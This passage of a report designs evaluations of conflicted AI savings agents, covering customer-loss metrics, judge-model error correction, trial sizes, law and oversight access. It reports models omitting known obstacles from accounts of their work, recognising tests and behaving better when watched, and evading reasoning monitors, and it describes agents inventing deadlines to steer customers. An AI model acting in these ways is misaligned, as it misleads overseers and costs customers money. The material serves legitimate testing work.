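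The name "manipulation-related loss" is too specific, because the formula measures steering, whether or not it involves manipulation. The loss is £25.20 whether the conflicted agent gained the extra 18 customers in every 100 by inventing a deadline, listing the sponsored account first, searching only a partner's list or, if it had permission to act, simply opening the account.

A third arm can help separate these explanations. Its agent has the same commission and instruction to favour the account, but a filter removes specific tactics, such as invented deadlines and false claims about the rival bank. If 22% of its customers take the sponsored account, the tactics account for 8 of the 18 points, or £11.20 of the loss. The other £14 comes from other kinds of steering. The filter must not change the rest of the conversation, because a clumsier agent would sell less even if the tactics had no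 effect.

The tester should also find out what customers believed. Right after they choose, she can ask them what the best alternative paid and whether they had to decide that day. Then she can show them the correct figures and let them switch for free. If most of the extra buyers switch, their first choice probably depended on false or missing information. If they stay, they may value something the formula left out, although people also tend to defend choices they have made.

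The difference between the two averages combines customers' gains and losses. If the sponsored account is the best one for some customers, a conflicted agent will lead them to it more often, and their gains will offset other customers' losses. A tester should therefore report results for those customers separately from results for everyone else.

Counting wrong choices is no substitute for measuring loss. Ning gives the example of a buyer facing options worth 100, 99 and 0. One buyer picks the best option 90% of the time and the worthless one otherwise, and gets 90 on average. Another picks the best option only 80% of the time but otherwise takes the one worth 99, and gets 99.8. In general,

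average loss = (1 − accuracy) × average loss when the choice is wrong

### Deciding which option was best

The savings example is easy to judge because both accounts give the same access to the money and one pays more. The University of Bayreuth's experiment was easy to judge for a similar reason, since one fund provider was certain to leave the investor with less. An evaluation should include many such cases, because nobody can dismiss the loss as a matter of preference.

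In other cases, the tester can start with the customer's conditions. The saver in the first example wanted £3,000 within easy reach and nothing locked away for more than a year, so a two-year bond is not her best option even though it pays the most, at 5%. The tester removes unsuitable products and ranks the rest by how much money the customer would have after fees, tax and expiring bonuses. The list has to cover the whole market on that day, because if it covers only the products the agent found, the measured loss can't include accounts the agent left out.

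Suitability alone is too weak a benchmark. The 3.8% and 4.5% accounts both meet all of the saver's conditions, so a check limited to suitability would pass either one and miss the £140.

Risk makes the ranking harder. Suppose one product turns £1,000 into a certain £1,030, while another is equally likely to return £1,300 or £800. The risky product returns £1,050 on average, so a customer who doesn't mind risk loses £20 by choosing the safe one. Economists often represent a more cautious customer with a logarithmic utility function, in which each extra pound matters less than the one before. The certain amount she would accept in place of the risky product is then

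√(1,300 × 800) ≈ £1,020

The safe product is better for her by about £10. The same recommendation can therefore be a loss for one customer and good advice for another. Nobody can observe a customer's exact attitude to risk, but a tester can repeat the calculation for a range of plausible attitudes and count only the losses that appear in all of them. This will understate the total, but the losses it counts will be hard to dispute.

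Something outside the product category may also serve the customer's goals better. Someone who owes £2,000 on a credit card at 25% interest would gain more by repaying it than by opening any savings account. The tester has to decide in advance whether "available options" means only savings accounts or anything the customer could do with the money.

The tester should also record customers' goals before they talk to the agent, because the agent can otherwise change the benchmark. If it frightens a saver about unfamiliar banks and the tester then records that she prefers a famous one, the measured loss falls to zero. Ideally, the people who rank the options don't know which product has a sponsor and haven't seen the agent's recommendations. Measuring loss will still require some judgement. Ning acknowledges that the welfare results depend on the values and costs assigned to the invented subscriptions,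 and any figure for customer loss depends on similar assumptions.

### The customers behind the average

An average loss of £25.20 could mean that 18 more customers in every 100 lose £140 each. It could also mean that one customer in every 100 loses £2,520, perhaps because someone couldn't pay the rent and the agent steered them into an expensive loan. The average is the same in both cases, but the second is much worse for the person affected.

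One remedy is to report the largest losses as well. In Ning's simulated market, with every combination of offers counted equally, the buyer with a calculator lost 8.22 units on average, but at least 70.20 in the worst 5% of decisions and at least 126 in the worst 1%. The buyer that saw correct totals lost 13.23 on average, at least 83.40 in the worst 5% and at least 138 in the worst 1%. It also accepted a deal worse than buying nothing in 24.81% of decisions, compared with 3.56% for the buyer with a calculator. A bank could report the same figures for its agent's customers. The rate of deals worse than buying nothing is especially useful because it counts people who would have been better off ignoring the agent.

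These figures still don't show who suffered the largest losses. A tester should report results separately for people who are in debt, have very little saved or struggle with the language, and should express losses as a share of income as well as in pounds. She should choose the groups before seeing the results, because checking dozens of groups will probably produce an alarming result by chance.

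### Checking the judge

Testers may have to label many thousands of messages to find out which tactics an agent used, and they usually leave most of this to a model judge. They can check the judge by having people label a sample of the same messages without seeing its answers. They can then estimate the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of manipulative messages it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of honest messages it doesn't flag.

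Even a fairly good judge can give a very misleading total when manipulation is rare. If 5% of an agent's messages are manipulative and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, it flags 4.5% of all messages correctly and another 9.5% wrongly. The report would say 14%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

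corrected rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) gives the true 5%.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the human labels behind it. Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty. If people have labelled 100 manipulative and 100 honest messages in this example, the margin of error around the 5% is about 7 percentage points, even if the judge has classified millions of messages. Labelling 900 honest messages instead of 100 reduces it to about 2.4 points. When manipulation is rare, most of the labelling effort should therefore go into honest messages, because false alarms cause most of the error.

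Google DeepMind's study shows how hard it is to label manipulation. On clear examples, its judge found 93.8% of the manipulative messages, and 92.8% of those it flagged were manipulative. On harder examples, only 69.9% of its flags were correct. Akbulut and colleagues drew the harder examples from messages that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, so they can't show how much manipulation both versions missed. To estimate that, a validation set also needs a random sample of messages the judge did not flag.

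In another small check, experts agreed more with the judge than with ordinary raters. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge had learned a more stable concept of manipulation. But agreement between the experts and the judge was only 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When people agree so little, the correction formula lacks a reliable ground truth. Narrower questions, such as whether the agent stated a deadline that doesn't exist, should produce better labels.

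Comparing two agents creates a more dangerous problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates can differ between the systems it is judging, and that using one set of error rates for both can reverse the result. Suppose the neutral agent manipulates in 5% of messages and the conflicted agent in 20%, but so subtly that the judge catches only a quarter of the conflicted agent's attempts. With specificity still at 90%, the judge flags 14% of the neutral agent's messages and 13% of the conflicted agent's. If the tester corrects both figures using error rates measured on the neutral agent, she gets 5% for the neutral agent and 3.75% for the conflicted one, and wrongly concludes that the conflict of interest reduced manipulation.

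Something similar happened with real models in Fiedler's tests, where judges marked answers to exam questions. A judge's score was its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge would score 1 and one no better than chance would score 0. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Assuming the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

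The remedy is to label a sample from each arm, though this won't make a poor judge reliable. In the invented case, correcting the conflicted agent's 13% with the judge's error rates for that arm gives the right answer of 20%. But if chance had raised the 13% to 14%, the corrected figure would have been almost 27%.

A published result should therefore give the raw and corrected rates, the judge's error rates in each arm with margins of error, and the number of human labels. It should also say how many messages the judge failed to label, since missing labels made models look better in the replication of the flight test.

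### How many people a trial needs

The size of a trial depends mainly on the smallest effect it needs to detect. For two proportions, a standard formula for the number of people in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of customers who take the worse product in the two arms. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a trial of two identical agents would report a difference only one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To detect a rise from 10% to 13%, the formula gives

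7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770 people per arm

Detecting the rise from 12% to 30% in the savings trial would take about 77 people per arm. A rise from 10% to 11.5% would take about 6,700 per arm to detect, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

Rare, severe losses are hard to detect. If one customer in 100 loses £2,520 and nobody in the neutral arm does, the trial needs about 780 people per arm. That is ten times as many as the savings trial, although the average loss is the same, and only about eight people would suffer the loss. Effects on small groups are even harder to detect. A tester who recruited at random would need about 35,400 people per arm to detect a rise from 10% to 13% among people who make up 5% of customers, so it would be better to recruit that group deliberately.

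Errors by the judge also increase the sample size needed. Suppose the outcome is the share of conversations with a manipulative message, and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% in both arms. A true rise from 10% to 13% then appears as a rise from 18% to 20.4%, and the sample needed increases from 1,770 to about 4,200 conversations per arm.

Tests without people can produce thousands of conversations cheaply, but repeated runs of one script resemble each other and mostly show how the agent responds to that script. For this reason, Ning treats the scenario, not the individual answer, as the independent unit in the simulated market. A common adjustment multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per script and ρ is how strongly they correlate. With 20 runs per script and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 4.8, so 1,770 conversations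 become about 8,500, spread over 425 different scripts.

### What the law would ask an evaluator to show

The same £25.20 could be strong evidence under one law and almost irrelevant under another.

| Rule | Must the evaluator identify a technique? | Must customers lose money? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Yes: subliminal, manipulative or deceptive | Significant harm, financial or other, has to be at least reasonably likely | In force since February 2025 |
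| UK consumer law | Usually a misleading or aggressive practice | No minimum loss; the main question is the effect on decisions | Current rules in force since April 2025 |
| FCA Consumer Duty | No | Foreseeable harm is enough | In force since July 2023 |
| US duties on investment advisers | No | No, a badly disclosed conflict can be enough | Long-standing; the SEC dropped a stricter proposal for AI in June 2025 |

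### The EU's high threshold

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply. First, someone must sell, supply or use the system. Second, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Third, those techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Fourth, the resulting decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

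Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", the European Commission doesn't require anyone to have intended the manipulation. A system that learned manipulative techniques in training can fall under the ban. So can a system whose influence people notice but can't resist, which is close to this report's definition of manipulation. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate precautions, so a bank's testing records could matter in a legal case.

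The harm condition is the main obstacle. The guidelines list severity, the number of people affected, their vulnerability, how long the harm lasts and whether it can be reversed, but they set no minimum financial loss. They also say the effect on the individual should always be material and significant, so a regulator probably couldn't add up 18,000 losses of £140 and call the total significant harm. A saver with £20,000 who loses £140 can also move her money next year. The borrower who loses £2,520 has a much stronger case. The European Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly because it carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

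An ethical experiment cannot demonstrate significant harm directly, so Akbulut and colleagues measured smaller effects. An evaluator would have to measure how much the agent changes low-stakes decisions, then calculate what the same decisions would cost real customers. This approach is compatible with the law, which covers harm that is reasonably likely and requires a plausible causal link. A trial with a neutral arm would be unusually good evidence of that link.

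Recital 29, part of the Act's introductory text, adds that common and legitimate commercial practices are not harmful manipulation in themselves if they comply with other laws, so a clearly labelled advert for the 3.8% account would be safe. A separate ban, which also requires significant harm, covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Mondaq's *Boundaries of AI* gives the example of AI that targets people in low-income areas with adverts for predatory financial products. That example is closer to the payday-loan test than to the savings case.

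The EU amended the Act in a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the obligations for high-risk systems but left the manipulation ban in force. The bans it added, which apply from 2 December 2026, concern intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

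### The UK's two tests

UK consumer law sets a lower threshold. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a misleading or aggressive practice is generally unfair if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have taken. If the practice targets a vulnerable group, the test uses the average member of that group instead. In *Agentic AI and consumers*, the CMA says the effect on people's decisions matters more than the technology. It adds that an agent that steers, pressures or misleads consumers against their economic interests is likely to break the law.

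The 18-point difference in the savings trial is directly relevant to this test, and the size of the loss matters less. The evaluator would still have to say what the agent did wrong, for example that it hid the commission or misdescribed the rival account. For some practices, the evaluator doesn't need to prove any effect. The Act bans businesses from falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time to rush the customer, so a transcript with an invented midnight deadline could be enough.

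The FCA's Consumer Duty goes further. It requires the financial firms the FCA regulates to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm and supporting customers in pursuing their financial objectives. An evaluator wouldn't have to identify a manipulative tactic. A bank that ran the savings trial, saw the £25.20 and kept the agent unchanged would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

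The Duty doesn't entitle every customer to the best product on the market. A bank may sell a 3.8% account while a rival pays 4.5%, provided the account offers fair value and the bank treats its customers properly. The comparison with the neutral arm is therefore more useful than the £140 itself, because it separates what customers ordinarily lose by not shopping around from what they lose because of the agent's conflict of interest.

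Mills concluded in July 2026 that this framework remains sound, and the firms and groups that responded to the review wanted guidance on applying the framework to AI more than they wanted new rules. According to the review, AI makes customer outcomes harder to test, especially when models change quickly. The review also warns that general-purpose AI tools could shape financial decisions without clear oversight, because the FCA regulates particular activities. Biased advice from a general chatbot could therefore fall outside the Duty, even though the same advice from a bank's agent could breach it.

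### Conflicts of interest in the US

US law on investment advice focuses on the conflict of interest itself. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 makes advisers fiduciaries, which means they must serve their clients' best interests. Under a 2019 interpretation by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an adviser must either eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully and fairly enough for the client to give informed consent. Regulation Best Interest, a related rule for brokers, forbids them to put their own interests ahead of a retail customer's when they make a recommendation.

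An evaluator could help to show a breach by proving that a commission the firm hadn't properly disclosed influenced its agent's advice. She wouldn't need to prove that anyone lost money. But a firm could disclose the commission clearly and its agent could still cost customers £25.20 each, since disclosure made little difference in the University of Bayreuth's experiment. Disclosure wouldn't excuse a plainly bad recommendation, because the firm would still have to advise its clients in their best interests. These duties cover advice about securities such as shares and funds, so an agent that recommended only ordinary savings accounts would usually fall outside them.

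In July 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule for brokers and advisers that use predictive data analytics, a term broad enough to include AI agents. Firms would have had to test such technology for conflicts of interest before using it and periodically afterwards, and to eliminate or neutralise the effect of any conflict that put their interests ahead of investors'. Disclosure alone would not have been enough. A firm could have used a trial with a neutral arm to show that it had done this. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and left the older duties in place.

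## Test settings that would give credible results

A bank could test its agent for conflicts of interest, as the SEC's withdrawn rule would have required, and still get a falsely reassuring result if it tested only the underlying model, on polite invented customers with no money to move. Such a test would leave out most of the ways the agent could harm a real customer.

### What a credible test includes

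A tester should examine the service that customers use, not just the model inside it. The same model could recommend the 4.5% account in one app and the 3.8% account in another, because the second app's instructions name a partner or its search covers only twelve providers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a draft scheme for certifying agents. The scheme identifies an agent by its model and version, the software and settings around the model, its tools, its access rights, the environment it runs in, its accountable owner and the date. A manipulation test should also cover the commission contracts, the screens customers see and the agent's memory of each customer.

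The test needs a neutral arm, but deleting a line about the partner account from the agent's instructions may not be enough to make it neutral. If the agent learned to sell in training or can search only the partner's list, it will still favour that account.

The agent also needs permission to act over several weeks. A test that ends with a recommendation can't detect manipulation through pre-selected options, one-tap approvals or misleading year-end reports. A test limited to one conversation can't show whether the agent sends messages when the customer is more vulnerable, such as the evening after an expensive car repair. It also can't show how customers' behavior changes, since someone who reads the first approval screen carefully may tap through the tenth without reading it.

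Leaving out people with little money or limited English makes a study easier to run, but it tests the agent on the customers best able to resist manipulation. The stakes should be real, because people have little reason to check a rate if nothing depends on it. They should also be low enough that nobody suffers serious harm.

Full logs cover the instructions in force, every search and its raw results, all messages and screens, and each action the agent took. The agent's own summary cannot replace them. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. A savings agent that did the same might fail to load the best bank's rates and then present its list as complete, and only the log would show the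 failed search.

Finally, outsiders should assign customers to the versions, keep their own copy of the logs and follow an analysis plan they published beforehand. Otherwise the bank could pick a flattering definition of loss after seeing the results, or extend the trial until the figures improved. Outside control also guards against unintentional mistakes, such as the software errors that made models look good in the first attempt to replicate the flight test.

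### From a replica to real customers

No single setting meets all these requirements, because testers can try dangerous scenarios only where no real person can be hurt, and measuring real losses requires people who have something to lose. Testers can address this by using a sequence of settings, moving closer to real customers as the evidence improves.

| Setting | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
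|---|---|---|
| Replica of the service with synthetic accounts | How often the agent steers, and which part of the service causes it | Whether people would follow the agent |
| Paid participants with small real sums | How far the agent changes people's choices | What people would do with their own savings |
| Limited release with random assignment | What the conflict of interest costs the bank's customers | Rare or slow harms, or the behaviour of later versions |
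| Continuing shopper audits and log review | Whether the agent's behaviour changes after launch | What caused a change, unless some customers keep a neutral version |

The replica is a working copy of the bank's app, connected to invented accounts with months of plausible transactions. The tester can run the same customer through the service many times, changing only the commission, the search list or the approval screen. She can also find out whether the agent would push an expensive loan on someone who can't pay the rent. Simulated customers are adequate for this, but they agree too readily, so she should script some to refuse, stop replying or try to leave. If the agent invents deadlines in the replica, the bank should fix the agent before any real person uses it.

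In the next setting, each participant might get £100 to place in a study account and keep a year's worth of interest after four weeks. The best account would earn £4.50 and the sponsored one £3.80. Some people won't compare accounts to earn an extra 70p, though they would for £140, so the experiment could overstate the agent's influence. It could also understate that influence, because people who know they are in a study may be more alert.

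Participants should be free to look elsewhere, since that is a saver's main defence. In the public-policy part of Google DeepMind's study, Akbulut and colleagues barred participants from leaving the browser window because they could have discovered that the charities were invented. A study with invented savings accounts could avoid this problem by providing its own comparison site.

A limited release gives the best evidence of customer loss, but the result applies only to the version tested. Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models between the start of the review in late 2025 and its publication in July 2026. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) argues that validating once is not enough for AI systems that behave unpredictably and keep changing, and that even periodic reviews are too slow.

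A bank should rerun the replica tests whenever it changes the model, instructions, tools or commissions. Between changes, mystery shoppers with test accounts can look for problems, as they did with human advisers. The bank could also keep 2% of its customers on the neutral agent permanently as a comparison group. At a bank with 100,000 customers, that group would have 2,000 people, enough to reveal a substantial rise in steering.

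### A complete study of a savings agent

Suppose a bank already runs an agent that earns a commission on the 3.8% account, and a university team wants to know what this costs customers. The team recruits 9,600 of the bank's customers, each with up to £20,000 to save, for a twelve-week limited release. It randomly assigns 2,400 people to each of four groups:

- the current agent, with the commissions, instructions and search list the bank already uses
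- the current agent with a filter that blocks invented deadlines, false claims about rival banks and appeals to guilt
- a neutral agent that searches the whole market and has had no sales training
- no agent, only the bank's ordinary website

The last group, which the earlier shopping experiment lacked, lets the team tell how much the current agent harms people and how much help they lose by not having a neutral agent.

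The team reserves a quarter of the places in every group for people with less than £1,000 in savings, limited English or a recent bereavement. For someone with very little money, a delayed transfer may matter more than the interest rate, so the team also records missed bills and overdraft charges.

In each of the three agent groups, 800 people use a version that recommends accounts, 800 use one that prepares each transfer for approval, and 800 use one that acts alone within preset limits. Nobody gets more automation than they said they would accept. The team compares autonomy levels only among people who would have accepted all three, because the people most eager to delegate may also be the least likely to check. Each group of 2,400 is large enough to detect a rise from 10% to 13% in the share who end up in the worse account, but with only 800 people per group at a single autonomy level,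 the team could reliably detect only a rise to about 15%.

To limit customers' losses, the team lets the agent open only instant-access accounts that have deposit protection and pay at least 3.8%. A customer with £20,000 can therefore lose at most about £32 in interest over twelve weeks. The team can't see under this limit what the agent would do with worse products, so it tests those only in the replica.

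The consent form says that the study compares several versions of a savings service, that the bank earns more from some accounts than from others, and that a customer could earn up to £35 less than in the best account. It doesn't say which version each person will use. It also doesn't mention that the bank will make up any shortfall, because people who expect a refund have less reason to check the rate.

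**Outcomes.** The main outcome is customer loss over the twelve weeks, with a projection for the full year. The team also measures:

- the share of customers in the sponsored account
- the largest 5% of losses
- the manipulative tactics in the agent's messages
- differences between the agent's reports and the log
- the time it takes to leave an account

The team asks a random quarter of customers what they think the best rate is, immediately after they choose. It doesn't ask everyone, because the question could prompt people to check.

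A twelve-week test ends before a twelve-month bonus expires. The team therefore uses the account's terms to estimate how much customers would lose when the bonus ends, then checks the logs a year later to see whether the agent moved them in time.

**Stopping rule.** An independent board reviews the results after four and eight weeks. It ends the current agent's part of the trial if the extra loss compared with the neutral agent is significant at the 0.1% level. Applying the usual 5% threshold at both reviews and again at the end would raise the risk of a false alarm to about 11%. Using 0.1% at the two reviews and 5% at the end keeps that risk close to 5%.

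If the agent causes someone to miss a bill, the team switches it off for that customer at once, without waiting for a statistical result. Five such cases stop that version for everyone. Good early results are never grounds for the board to end the trial, since some kinds of steering may appear only in later weeks.

**Debriefing.** At the end, each customer learns which version they used, what the best account paid and whether the bank earned a commission. The team quotes and corrects any false statement the agent made to that customer. Anyone whose agent led them to the lower rate gets the difference. Everyone can move to the best account with one tap, and the team records how many do.

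Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory comprehension quiz, and a savings study could do the same. But false beliefs can survive a correction, so the study team should contact participants again a month later and ask, for example, whether they still think the rival bank is unsafe. The team should also debrief people who dropped out, because they may have left after the agent treated them badly.

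### The ethics of exposing people to manipulation

Refunding customers doesn't fully address the objection that this study lets an agent manipulate people. A customer who was frightened into a decision has suffered process harm even if she gets her £32 back. Her consent is also incomplete, because researchers can't tell her exactly what the agent might do without changing the result.

Akbulut and colleagues avoided serious harm to participants by using invented funds and small bonuses, and a Google DeepMind ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised their study. But this design leaves open how people would behave with their own savings.

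A bank that tests its existing agent has a good reply to the objection. Customers in the current group get the service they would have got anyway, while the others get a filtered agent, a neutral one or none. The trial therefore reduces the number of people exposed to the conflict of interest while it runs, and its results may give the bank or a regulator a reason to remove the conflict for everyone.

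This reply doesn't justify every test. If the bank already knows that its agent invents deadlines, it should stop this instead of measuring the damage. The reply also doesn't justify adding a new commission or form of pressure as an experiment, because that would expose customers to something they wouldn't otherwise face. Those experiments should be run in the replica, or with paid participants using invented products and small sums. A bank that hasn't launched its agent has no existing practice to test. It could release the neutral version first and add a commission only if the earlier settings gave good evidence that customers wouldn't be worse off.

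The objection is strongest for people in financial trouble, especially with loans, because a refund can't reverse an eviction. A trial shouldn't assign desperate borrowers to an agent that might steer them into expensive debt. But excluding vulnerable people from every study would be a mistake, because the bank would then release the agent to them without knowing how it affects them. They can take part in a study of instant-access savings accounts if the board stops it at the first sign of hardship.

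A bank can also avoid much of the problem by removing the conflict of interest. If it earns the same whichever account a customer chooses, it does not need a conflicted group. It would still have to test its agent, because models can favour famous banks even without a commission, but it could do most of this testing without exposing anyone to deliberate sales pressure.

### When the agent recognises a test

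A model that recognises it is being evaluated, which is called test awareness or evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would with a customer. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz adds that the earlier model was already highly aware of evaluations, sometimes without saying so, and argues that future versions will always recognise them unless OpenAI changes its approach. That prediction goes much further than OpenAI's finding, which compares two models and doesn't specifically concern financial advice. But the finding still makes it less reassuring when an artificial test detects no manipulation.

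Suppose an agent promotes the sponsored account to 30% of real customers, but only to 10% of those it recognises as part of a test. If it recognises half of the test conversations, the tester will measure 20%. Comparing it with a neutral agent doesn't correct this error. If the neutral agent promotes the account to 10% of customers whether or not it recognises a test, the tester will conclude that the conflict of interest adds 10 percentage points when it really adds 20. An instruction to favour a product may also make a conversation look more like a test, which would make the conflicted agent more likely to behave well.

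Testers can look for test awareness in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded or rewarded. However, this method detects only what the model writes down, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. A low count of such remarks is therefore weak evidence that a model believed the test was real.

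More realistic tests should give more credible results. An agent can easily recognise a customer as invented if she has exactly £20,000, states her age and goals in one tidy paragraph and has only two accounts to choose from. Real customers have untidy transaction histories, make spelling mistakes, ask about something else halfway through and change their minds.

An even better test would start from real conversations, used with the customers' permission and without identifying details, and have the agent write new replies. OpenAI applied a related idea to GPT-6 Astra, simulating internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex, to forecast how the model might misbehave. But the real customer's next message may not fit a savings agent's new reply, so a simulated customer would have to continue the conversation from there.

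The tester can then compare the results with live logs. Suppose the agent recommended the sponsored account in 300 of 1,000 live conversations, but in only 200 when she reran the same openings with the same market data. Differences between real and invented customers can't explain that gap, and chance is very unlikely to. The agent may have recognised the test, or the replica may differ from the live service in some other way. Until she finds the cause, the tester shouldn't use the replica to estimate how often the agent steers real customers.

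A limited release reduces the problem further because its customers and their money are real. The bank should keep any mention of the trial out of the agent's instructions and use its usual account formats and tools. Even then, an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the agent is reliable in every setting, a caveat OpenAI added about its own model when it amended the GPT-6 Astra card in September.

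### What existing programmes test

The FCA's AI Lab could already host parts of this sequence. Its Supercharged Sandbox, where firms experiment with AI before launch, would suit a replica. AI Live Testing, where firms try systems in the market with the regulator's support, would suit a limited release.

The Mills Review recommends expanding the Lab and warns of personalised manipulation, but its executive summary doesn't connect the two and gives supporting innovation as the aim of the expansion. None of its seven headline recommendations mentions manipulation. Unless the FCA required a neutral arm as a condition of entry, a bank could test its agent's accuracy and security in the Lab without finding out whether the bank's commissions affect the agent's advice.

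Mills also recommends that the FCA build AI tools to find patterns across firms that no single firm can see, which might help after launch. Kurshan and colleagues similarly propose that regulators' own AI agents analyse anonymised data from many institutions. Such a system might detect that customers of five banks all started losing money after the banks adopted the same model, but establishing why would require trials with neutral arms.

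Hsu and colleagues propose reliability profiles, which are closer to a certificate for a single agent. Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, and the proposal is a working draft from September 2026. It is partly a response to a gap in US supervision. According to the draft, the federal banking agencies' April 2026 guidance leaves generative and agentic AI outside the rules on managing model risk.

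Each profile makes a limited claim that a tester can disprove. It defines the scope of an agent D as

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy level, O the conditions the agent works in, A⁺ and A⁻ the actions it may and may not take, and C the controls around it. For the savings agent, T might mean that the customer approves each transfer, and O might be instant-access savings for UK adults. A⁺ might include searching, opening accounts and transferring money, while A⁻ might include borrowing and investing. C might include a £20,000 limit and a full log.

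An agent that moved every customer into the 3.8% account could satisfy all these conditions. Hsu and colleagues limit their scheme to operational reliability, meaning whether an agent stays within its bounds, and say it doesn't cover matters such as fairness or legal compliance. A bank that presented a reliability profile as proof of honest advice would be misusing it.

The scheme would still be a good basis for a manipulation test. A profile includes minimum standards, and an agent that fails a safety standard can't get a profile, however well it performs on average. Hsu and colleagues could add a standard for steering, such as a rule that a commission must not raise the share of customers in the worse account by more than one percentage point. The profile also expires after a set period or a major change, which suits an agent whose model may be replaced within months. They already have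 one relevant check, under which the claim that a human controls the agent fails if approval logs show that people accept every request by reflex.

Profiles also come in three levels, depending on who supplied the evidence. At Level 1, the firm makes a claim using its own records. At Level 2, the firm tests the agent in its own environment, and at Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. The difference between Levels 2 and 3 is especially important for manipulation, because the firm may profit from the behaviour being tested.

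### What outsiders need to see

An independent evaluator needs to be able to turn off the commission and the related instructions, assign customers to versions at random, and read the logs. She also needs the commission contracts and a record of any sales training. She doesn't need customers' names, and she usually doesn't need the model's internal parameters.

AI companies already give some outsiders access of this kind. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an assessment of whether the model could help people misuse biology. OpenAI supplied several versions of the model with different safeguards switched on or off. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. An early version rarely refused one type of dangerous request when the outer filters were disabled. OpenAI then supplied an updated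 version that refused every request of that type.

The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so a test of the complete product would have missed the weakness. A financial evaluator should therefore test the whole service and also be able to test it with parts removed. For example, an app's filter might catch most invented deadlines while the agent behind it keeps producing them.

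Access can also cause conflict. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its safety work from inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme fell far short of that.

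Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that, by early December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding on whether models might act against users. Whoever is right, a bank and its evaluator should agree on the scope in writing before the work begins, so that the bank can't later exclude whichever part looks worst.

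Banks have legitimate concerns about giving evaluators access to customers' conversations about money, which are hard to anonymise. A message about a divorce and the sale of a house may identify someone even without a name. The evaluator could work on the bank's own secure systems, use only the conversations of customers who agreed to take part, and take away only statistics. But she should be able to check that the bank gave her all the relevant logs, for example by comparing them with the records of her own test accounts.

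Trade secrets need a similar compromise. Competitors could exploit the bank's exact instructions or commission rates, so the evaluator could read these on site and publish only their effects. Customers can understand that an instruction costs them an average of £25.20 a year without seeing its wording. The bank could have thirty days to correct factual errors and protect confidential details, but no right to block publication.

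Cost is a weaker objection for a large bank. If 30% of the current group, 22% of the filtered group and 12% of the neutral group took the sponsored account, compensation in the twelve-week study would be about £50,000, even if each of these customers had the full £20,000. Staff, software and the replica would cost much more, but in the earlier example the conflict of interest cost the bank's 100,000 customers £2.52 million a year.

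For a small firm, the full sequence could cost more than the agent earns. Hsu and colleagues recommend cheap checks for every agent and expensive ones for those that could do more harm. An agent that only explains withdrawal terms might need just a few replica tests, while one that earns commissions and moves money without asking should be tested on real people. Small firms that buy the same agent from a supplier could share the cost of a replica, though each would still have to test its own commissions and instructions.

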